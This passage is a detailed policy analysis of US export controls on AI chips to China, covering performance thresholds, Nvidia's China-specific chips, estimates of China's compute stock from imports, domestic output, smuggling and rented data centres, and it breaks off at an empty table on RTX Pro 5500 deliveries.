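A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres only has to stay below 4,800.

The density test is meant to discourage buyers from connecting many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to get the arithmetic performance of a few large ones. A US official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such arrangements "chiplet workarounds". The table implies a TPP ceiling for each die size, below which a data-centre chip needs neither a licence nor a notice. The ceiling is 1,600 for a die of up to 500 square millimetres. It rises with area to 2,400 at 750 square millimetres and stays there up to 1,500 square millimetres, which is more than a single die can cover.

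The H20's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its TPP ceiling is 2,400. Nvidia gave it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the ceiling, and its density is 2.9. A buyer who pools H20s pays for 6.7 full-size dies to get the arithmetic of one H100, so the density test works for arithmetic. But those 6.7 H20s also have eight times the H100's memory bandwidth, which the rule didn't count. The rule had also dropped the link test, so the H20 could have the full 900 GB/s links that the H800 had lost.

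In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* says the requirement applies to memory with bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. It covers only memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer builds the memory into a larger product, only that product's controls apply. Huawei could therefore no longer legally import the memory for its own accelerators, but a Chinese company could still buy it as part of an H20. The Institute for Progress reports that the plan leaked almost six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

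US export controls first took account of a finished chip's memory bandwidth in April 2025, through a notice to Nvidia rather than a published rule. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covers any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls extended to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments.

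In July 2025, as part of a trade truce, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, Fortune (2025) reported. By October it had approved limited exports, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). But by then Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is a chip's main working memory, and the total includes both high-bandwidth memory and the GDDR memory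 of graphics cards. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau is at most half of the total shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of every shipment.
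- The buyer screens its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use.

The application must list the chip's link speed and memory capacity, but the rule sets no ceiling for either.

The volume condition discourages designing chips specially for China, as Nvidia did with the H20. Because the condition limits exports to half of American sales, an exporter could not use this route for a chip sold only in China, even one far below both ceilings.

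### What applies now

As of December 2026, three sets of limits apply together. The October 2023 thresholds determine which chips need a licence because of their arithmetic performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) revised the entry containing these thresholds in January 2025, but the numbers seem to have stayed the same, since multiples that the Institute for Progress published in October 2025 still fit them. The April 2025 notice extends the licence requirement to chips with fast memory or links. The January 2026 rule determines which licence applications have a realistic chance of approval. A further rule, from November 2026, covers overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

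| Chip | TPP | TPP relative to H100 | Bandwidth relative to H100 | Direct sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5500 | below 4,800 | below 0.30 | 0.42 | no licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 1.19 | licence under the April 2025 notice |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.61 | licence, case by case |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 | licence, case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.43 | licence, case by case |
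| GB300 | 60,000 | 3.79 | 2.39 | licence, refusal presumed |

The first row assumes that the RTX Pro 5500 complies with the limits, as Tom's Hardware reports. A workstation card stays within the arithmetic limit only if its TPP is below 4,800, so the RTX Pro 5500's 8-bit speed should be under 600 TFLOP/s. That is still up to twice the H20's speed. The GB300's TPP is calculated from its 4-bit speed, which gives the highest score (15,000 × 4). The other rows have the same TPP in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

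The A100 has a higher TPP than the H20 but less memory bandwidth, and neither measure matches decode performance in every case. In the measurements with DeepSeek-R1, an H20 generated about 36% as many tokens as an H800, although it has 15% of the H800's TPP and 119% of its bandwidth. In the calculation for sessions of 142,000 tokens on 16 chips, the H20 outperformed both the A100 and the H100, though it has the lowest TPP of the three.

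The bureau chose TPP to identify chips useful for training advanced AI, which its 2023 rule describes as the chips of concern. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, as does prefill, so TPP ranks chips about right for both. It became a less suitable measure later, when running models became a large part of AI development.

### Why published multiples differ

Analysts often describe a chip as some multiple of "the threshold", but their figures for the same chip can differ threefold depending on whether they use a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600 or 4,800. For example, Nvidia was reportedly designing the B30A for China in 2025 with half the performance of its B300, or a TPP of about 30,000. That is 18.75 times the lower threshold and 6.25 times the higher one. The Institute for Progress puts the B30A at more than 18 times "the thresholds", which is true only of the lower one.

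| Chip | TPP | Multiple of 1,600 | Multiple of 2,400 | Multiple of 4,800 | Multiple of 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 15,832 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

All these multiples are correct, but they use different thresholds. The strictest is a TPP of 1,600, at which a compact modern chip needs a licence. For a full-size die like the H20's, the practical ceiling is 2,400. The 4,800 threshold applies at any density and is the only limit on arithmetic performance for workstation cards.

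The score also depends on the number format. The B30A exceeds the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 only because of its 4-bit speed, which gives it a score of about 30,000. In 8-bit arithmetic it would score about 20,000, and its memory bandwidth of about 4 TB/s is also under the limit. Using speeds with sparsity would double the H100's score to 31,664, but the rules don't allow that.

### Chips built to the limits

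Nvidia has responded to each new limit by cutting the property that the limit counts and keeping most of the rest.

| Chip | Limit it had to meet | Its value | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | links under 600 GB/s | 400 | the A100's arithmetic and memory |
| H800 | links under 600 GB/s | 400 | the H100's arithmetic and memory |
| H20 | TPP under 2,400 | 2,368 | fast memory, full links |
| RTX Pro 6000D | memory bandwidth, apparently 1.4 TB/s | about 1.4 TB/s | more arithmetic than an H20 |
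| RTX Pro 5500 | memory bandwidth, apparently 1.4 TB/s | 1.398 TB/s | 84 GB of memory |

The last limit is the least certain. Nvidia's filing mentions the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and gives no lower number. But Nvidia is unlikely to have chosen about 1.4 TB/s for two different cards by chance, and press reports in 2025 also put the limit there. The words "or combination thereof" may explain the gap, since they allow the government to restrict a chip with less memory bandwidth than the H20.

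Buyers keep the chips they bought before a limit changed, so a new limit takes time to work. In *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect. The lag is longer for inference, because chips too old to train leading models can still run them. Chinese laboratories will therefore be using H800s and H20s for years after sales stopped.

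### The dispute over the H20

Opponents of H20 sales argue that the chip gives China what the controls were meant to deny it. Somala argues that running models has itself become a driver of AI progress. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer and produce data for training their successors. Agents work for hours, and a laboratory with more inference capacity can run more automated AI researchers at once. An early lead could then grow, because the first discoveries make the next generation of automated researchers better.

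The Institute for Progress made a similar case shortly before the April notice. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which the institute estimated would have more than doubled the country's stock. It also made a legal argument based on US rules that forbid exports for use in a Chinese supercomputer. It calculated that buyers would have to spread the order over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 chips each, to stay under the limit that defines a supercomputer. That limit is also based on arithmetic speed, and 2,700 H20s at 74 TFLOP/s each in the chip's 32-bit format add up to about 200,000 TFLOP/s.

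Both pieces rely partly on the claim that an H20 is 20% faster than an H100 at inference. The claim holds for small batches but not for DeepSeek's models in large batches. It is stronger for research agents, whose long sessions benefit from the H20's extra memory when they run on small groups of chips.

Somala also argues that a chip one generation old gives 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one. That fits the A100, which has 61% of the H100's bandwidth. It doesn't fit the H100, which scores about 4% of a GB300 in a rack on Epoch AI's index. In another of Somala's calculations, China runs almost twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware, because its models are 30 times as efficient. But DeepSeek has published its methods, so American companies can use them too.

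Nvidia and the officials who backed sales instead compare the H20 with the chips American companies can buy, and they consider it dated and well behind. The GB300 has 25 times the H20's TPP. In the calculation for long agent sessions, one GB300 replaced 6 to 12 H20s, or many more if the H20 systems are poorly tuned. On this view, China gains useful capacity but stays far behind.

Their second, longer-term argument, according to Fortune, is that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market. Every H20 that a Chinese company installs is a sale Huawei doesn't make, and it gives engineers another reason to write software for Nvidia's chips. Ant Group's engineers, for example, tuned SGLang for H20s when they could have been writing software for Huawei's chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way for the H200, Under Secretary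 Jeffrey Kessler argued in its statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

American chip sales take business from Huawei if it could make more chips but lacks customers. If it already sells every chip it can make, a ban on American chips leaves Chinese companies with less computing power and gives Huawei few extra sales. The Institute for Progress argues that manufacturing, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. It estimates that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced AI processors, and that 5–20% of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, compared with 60–80% of Nvidia's. For 2026, it expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs.

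These estimates make the argument about lost customers weak in the short run. They are less informative about the next decade, because a company that sells everything it makes can still charge more when it has no competitor, and invest the money in new factories. The institute also argues that Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers whatever Washington does, by telling companies not to buy American chips. China's regulators did this with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025. The institute expected such bans to be short-lived because Huawei can't meet demand. Chinese companies have since placed large orders for the RTX Pro 5500.

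Opponents also compare the H20 with the H100 and with Chinese chips, while supporters compare it with the newest American racks. An H20 can be the best chip a Chinese company can legally buy and still be several times slower than a GB300. The opponents' point is hard to dispute when counting automated AI researchers, because every H20 sold adds capacity to run agents. Supporters then have to base their case on the size of America's remaining lead and the long-term effect on Huawei.

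### Would a bandwidth limit close the gap?

The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to cover inference chips. The first is to restrict any data-centre chip packaged with export-controlled memory. This reuses an existing definition but would miss the RTX Pro 5500, which uses GDDR7. The second is to make memory bandwidth a control parameter alongside TPP and performance density. The January 2026 rule includes a bandwidth figure that counts all types of DRAM, but only as a condition for lenient review. A chip with a low TPP doesn't need a licence under the published rules, however fast its memory is. Only the April 2025 notice uses bandwidth to decide whether a chip needs a licence.

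Buyers can get around a per-chip limit by pooling slower chips, a weakness the density test was supposed to fix for arithmetic. Three RTX Pro 5500s together have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20 and more than twice the memory.

Liu's formulas give a rough estimate of how well such a pool would run research agents. The next table uses the same assumptions as the GB300 comparison, with full attention and sessions of 142,000 tokens.

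| | 16 H20s | 32 RTX Pro 5500s | 48 RTX Pro 5500s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 64 | 45 | 67 |
| Total memory (GB) | 1,536 | 2,688 | 4,032 |
| Sessions held | 37 | about 100 | about 180 |
| Tokens per second, total | 1,800 | about 2,000 | about 3,700 |
| Tokens per second per session | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Rated power (kW) | 6.4 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

Two cards match one H20 in total output, despite together having only 70% of its bandwidth. Spreading the experts over more cards leaves more memory for caches, so each reading of the weights serves more sessions. Arithmetic speed also limits the H20s at this session length. Each card would need about 200 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic to keep up with its memory, a third of what the 4,800 limit allows. With sparse attention, two cards still produce slightly more than one H20.

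However, each session runs at less than half the speed on the cards. The 32 cards also draw three times as much power as the 16 H20s, though the Institute for Progress points out that China has several times America's generating capacity. The network is the weakest part of the estimate. Liu's measurements on the H20 cluster suggest a network delay of roughly 10 milliseconds per step at this number of sessions per chip. If none of that delay overlapped with other work, it would reduce the cards' output by about a sixth. The delay could be longer for the cards because they have no dedicated links. Nobody appears to have published a test of a large model on such a pool.

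The bandwidth limit also does little to restrict prefill. Two cards could have up to four times the arithmetic of an H20. The limit pushes Nvidia towards slower memory and more arithmetic. A Chinese company that already owns H20s could use the cards for prefill and its H20s for decode.

Lowering the limit further would raise the number of cards per agent and the cost of power, servers and engineering. It would also start to affect ordinary graphics cards, since Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1.8 TB/s. A limit on memory capacity per chip would hurt long sessions more directly, because every card must hold its share of the weights before it can hold any caches. With 48 GB per card instead of 84, the 32 cards in the table would not have room for even one session. No rule since 2022 has included such a limit.

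Pooling would still work with enough cards, because each card in a larger group holds fewer weights. Pooling doesn't get around a cap on total volume. The January 2026 rule caps volume at half of American shipments, but only for chips that need a licence under that rule. The RTX Pro 5500 doesn't need one, so Chinese companies can buy as many as Nvidia will sell them.

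## How many of these chips exist and who can use them

Mainland China had chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 15 million, or 7.5 times as many. The American stock was about 3.6 times as large by memory bandwidth and about 3 times as large by memory capacity. The H20 chip accounts for much of the difference between these ratios.

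The fullest public count of the Chinese stock is the supply-side article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, from spring 2026. Zakaria's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a companion article rounds it to 2.7 million), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total has four parts:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
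| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Company accounts give a fairly firm basis for the first two rows. The other two are informed guesses.

### Legal imports

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates them by splitting Nvidia's quarterly computing revenue among chip types, based on the company's remarks to investors, and dividing each share by an estimated price. H20s made up about 13% of this revenue from February 2024 to April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, puts Chinese spending on H20s at almost $18 billion. At $12,000 per chip, that buys 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch's import data, lists 1,495,352. That figure is too precise, because Epoch's price range for 2024 is $10,000 to $15,000, and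 $18 billion buys anywhere from 1.2 million to 1.8 million chips in that range.

The A100 figure of 197,789 is even less reliable. Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere until October 2022, so Epoch AI infers the Chinese share from Nvidia's disclosures about its revenue in China. Epoch's data also start in 2022, so the figure probably leaves out A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2020 and 2021. On the other hand, no estimate subtracts chips that have broken down. Epoch puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, and the A100s from 2022 are now four years old.

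Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch's count of Chinese-owned chips covers legal imports and Huawei's output. These shares are by owner rather than location, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company based in one country may build its data centres in another.

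### Chinese-made chips

Huawei made about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2024 and 2025, which on paper equal 700,000 H100s. Nine smaller makers, including Alibaba and Baidu, add about 1.2 million weaker chips, equal to 204,000 H100s.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, the brokerage Bernstein projected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 Ascends in total. Epoch AI relies mostly on SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei also used processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and imported memory.

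The conversion to H100s depends on Huawei's specifications. If a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the 650,000 910Cs are equivalent to 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure starts from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. For 2025, Zakaria assigned a range of likely values to each unknown, drew from those ranges at random 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median rose 30%, from 240,000, after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

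Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two separate ways. The first starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, most of them in the Supermicro case and in one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch discounts these allegations because some may be false, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect roughly a quarter of all smuggling, which gives 530,000 H100-equivalents.

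The second estimate starts from sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch assumes that half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

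Trade records support a large figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap equals about 180,000 H100s at the Supermicro case's ratio of chips to dollars, though some of those chips may already be in Epoch's database. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutes, which bypasses the street market, as one of three likely routes.

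ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters harder to run. This should matter less for running AI agents than for a training run on thousands of chips, because a group of 8 or 16 chips can run many agents.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were sitting unused in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. That works out to more than all the chips China legally imported from 2022 to 2025.

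The remaining obstacle is Chinese policy, as Beijing has yet to approve large imports into the mainland. Several big internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, and intermediaries have brought in small quantities by indirect routes. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so exporters needed American permission to send the chips there.

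Approval might not make many H200s available to run agents. AsiaOne cites a July report that total approvals could stay below 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to train models on H200s but run the finished models on Chinese processors. A laboratory could still use H200s for its agents' experiments, which would free other chips to run the agents.

### Rented chips and the rule of 19 November 2026

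Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, either by renting them from cloud providers or by building data centres there. ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 1 million H100-equivalents by adding up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplying the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. An analysis from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese customers can't be renting more than that, but this upper bound is too high to narrow ChinaTalk's range.

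Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on these chips, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. That delay matters little when the whole job runs inside one data centre. Receiving instructions a fraction of a second late doesn't noticeably slow a research agent that works for hours.

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed such arrangements. A new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips to China.

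Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a TPP (the arithmetic score from the earlier export rules) of 12 million, counting all the chips that a data centre provides to Chinese companies. Dividing the threshold by each chip's score gives the number of chips that fit under it:

| Chip | TPP | Chips under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

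Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator with the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have to spread them over about 1,350 separate data centres to stay under the threshold, so the rule covers nearly all the large deployments in ChinaTalk's estimate.

The threshold is based only on arithmetic performance, so it allows more agent capacity than it appears to. By TPP, 200 GB300s equal 758 H100s, but on Epoch's inference index they have the agent capacity of about 5,000 H100s. A Chinese company could rent that much capacity at each of several unconnected sites without any supplier needing a licence under this rule.

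The rule didn't shut down existing deployments. Operators that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator without a licence could therefore keep serving Chinese customers with the chips it has but would risk losing access to new ones, so the rented stock could stay in use for some time without growing. The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. How much China loses depends mostly on how many licences the bureau grants.

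### Two checks on the total

The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates how many chips China has bought from the work Chinese companies need done. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses require the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock, or 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds 128,000. Corvino assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and dividing the sum by 20% gives a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. The total is 5.6 million if the share is 10%, and 1.9 million if it is 30%.

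The result matches Zakaria's, but that is weak evidence that either is right. Corvino's 559,000 chips already include idle time, so dividing by 20% counts it twice. About 271,000 chips are working at a given moment, which is the 237,000 plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 8,760 hours). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million.

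A reader's comment on Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics usually are, it equals 1.6 million H100s. Both checks suggest the true total could be well below 2.8 million.

### Older chips outside China

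The countries that buy the newest chips also own most of the older ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025 for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million from its revenue model.

Epoch AI fits a curve to press reports to estimate how many of these 4 million chips are H100s and how many are H200s. On that curve, the H200's share of Hopper shipments rises from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter and 85% in early 2025. Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s by the start of 2026, and about 700,000 of them were unsold. That leaves roughly 1.3 million H200s and 2.7 million H100s among the 4 million. Together they have as much memory bandwidth as about 4.6 million H100s and as much memory capacity as about 5.0 million.

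Epoch doesn't count A100s outside China separately, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Nvidia's computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when the A100 was its main product. If A100s made up four-fifths of that, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, Nvidia sold 600,000 to 900,000 of them. Subtracting China's 200,000 leaves 400,000 to 700,000, plus an unknown number sold in other years. The 400,000 to 700,000 works out to the equivalent of only 130,000 to 220,000 H100s.

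The rest of the world's older Nvidia chips alone therefore have about nine times the arithmetic speed of the chips China imported legally, but only about two and a half times the bandwidth. These older chips add little to what their owners could do with newer ones. Huang also reported sales of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which equal about 7.6 million H100s by arithmetic speed and far more on Epoch's index.

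### Recounting China's stock by memory

One million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic speed, but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth or capacity. The next table shows the same conversions for all the chips in mainland China at the end of 2025. It uses ChinaTalk's numbers for imports and Chinese-made chips, Epoch's for smuggled chips, and the specifications from earlier sections. The last three columns are in H100-equivalents.

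| Chips in mainland China | Number | By arithmetic | By bandwidth | By capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 194,000 | 319,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,786,000 | 1,794,000 |
| Ascend 910B, 910C | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 907,000 | 1,520,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 290,000 | 480,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 466,000 | 660,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
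| Total | 4.8 million | 2.0 million | 4.0 million | 5.0 million |

Some entries in the table rest on assumptions. The 910B is listed with half the memory and bandwidth of the 910C, because the 910C joins two processors of the 910B's type. The smaller Chinese makers' chips are assumed to have the same ratio of memory to arithmetic speed as the 910B. Half of the smuggled Hoppers are assumed to be H200s, and all of the smuggled Blackwells are assumed to be B200s. The table leaves out about 35,000 AMD chips, whose combined arithmetic speed equals that of 22,000 H100s.

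H20s provide 11% of mainland China's arithmetic speed but 45% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calls total bandwidth a rough proxy for the world's capacity to run AI models, and estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined 70 million TB/s. China's H20s account for 6.0 million of that, or 8.5%. Counting H20s, other legal imports and Huawei's chips, Chinese companies own about 14% of the world's bandwidth but just over 5% of its arithmetic speed.

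### The American and Chinese stocks compared

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly 75% of AI computing power is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. That puts about 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Counting by owner gives almost the same share, with Epoch AI estimating that the five largest American cloud and internet companies held 71%.

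Memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s is equivalent to 20.9 million H100s. Subtracting the 3.0 million in China's legal imports and Huawei chips leaves 17.9 million for the rest of the world. If the United States has 80% of non-Chinese bandwidth, as it does of non-Chinese arithmetic, it has about 14.3 million.

Memory capacity is harder to estimate because Google's chips are a large part of the American stock, and most of them have little memory relative to their arithmetic speed. Nvidia's chips outside China equal about 13% more H100s when counted by memory capacity than by arithmetic speed. A reasonable range for the United States is the memory capacity of 14 to 17 million H100s, and the next table uses 15 million.

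The table gives the American stock as a multiple of the Chinese one at the end of 2025, with an approximate 90% range in brackets:

| Chinese chips counted | By arithmetic | By bandwidth | By capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 13 (11–14) | 4.8 (4.2–5.5) | 4.0 (3.3–5.2) |
| All chips in mainland China | 7.5 (5–10) | 3.6 (2.8–4.3) | 3.0 (2.3–4.1) |
| Mainland chips and chips rented abroad | 5.0 (3.5–6.3) | 2.9 (2.3–3.4) | 2.4 (1.8–3.3) |

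The ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat errors in the separate estimates as independent and, except for capacity, take the American total as exact. Even so, the choice of measure changes the ratio about as much as the choice of which chips to count. Published claims that America leads by 13 to 1 and by 3 to 1 could both be based on the same data.

Comparing chips by bandwidth overstates the H20's value for some work. When running a DeepSeek model in large batches, an H20 produced 36% of an H800's output. At that rate, China's H20s are worth about 550,000 H100s, the mainland stock is worth 2.3 million by a mixture of measures, and the American lead is about 6.4 to 1. The Chinese stock looks much larger for long agent sessions on small groups of chips, where an H20 may be worth twice as much as an H100.

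But none of the three measures reflects what a rack of 72 linked Blackwells can do. If all 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 were in such racks, they would equal up to 75 million H100s on Epoch's index. For running agents, the American lead could therefore exceed 7.5 to 1, even though it is smaller on both memory measures.

### How 2026 changed the balance

According to one forecast from early 2026, China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 740,000 H100-equivalents when the chips are compared by 8-bit performance. In the forecast, legally imported H200s make up 60% of the total, or roughly 440,000 chips, Ascends make up 25%, and smuggled and illegally manufactured chips make up the rest. Rented chips are not included.

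More H200s reached Hong Kong than China was forecast to import, but most haven't entered the mainland. The Institute for Progress warned that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in chips made in 2026 from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. So far Beijing has prevented much of that reduction.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput, nearly five times the forecast. Half of them are Ascend 950PRs, a new model that avoids the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by using a slower type. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. It has 128 GB of memory but reads only 1.6 TB/s, half as much as a 910C. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The remaining 320,000 are Ascend 950DTs, which have faster memory for decode and which Huawei planned to start selling only in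 the last quarter of 2026.

Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Based on chip specifications, Nvidia's output for the year has 26 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's, at least 12 times the memory bandwidth and about 9 times the memory capacity. According to Epoch, the chip designer Broadcom shipped enough of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s, about as much arithmetic speed as all of mainland China had at the start of the year.

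Two groups of chips could still change China's position on memory. The H200s in Hong Kong equal 860,000 H100s in memory bandwidth and 1.06 million in memory capacity. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which would add the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s in bandwidth and 3.15 million in capacity. If all these chips reach the mainland, they will increase its end-2025 stock by about half in bandwidth and by more than four-fifths in capacity.

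## What buyers and operators do with these chips

Chinese companies have ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500 cards, but only about 1% of them are likely to arrive by early 2027. The orders therefore add little to the stock for now, but they are evidence of how much buyers value the cards.

Large buyers can test a chip on their own models before buying it, so their choices reflect software and reliability as well as specifications. But they compare a chip only with the alternatives available to them. A Chinese order for an RTX Pro 5500 shows that the card is worth its price to a company that can't legally buy a GB300, but not how the two chips compare.

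### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, over $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report from October. Two of its sources put orders from all Chinese customers above six million. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards in 2027 for all customers worldwide, and one said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5–10% of what they requested.

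Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia promised samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Two sources expect Nvidia to give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next data-centre platform, so output of the cards may not grow much.

By early November the orders had reached $70 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which relays a Bloomberg report, puts deliveries over the next few months at "some tens of thousands". Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives the period as four months. The 5–10% estimate did not specify a period, so it and the 1% figure could both be right if output rises during 2027.

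The table converts these shares of six million cards into H100-equivalents:

| Share delivered | Cards | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
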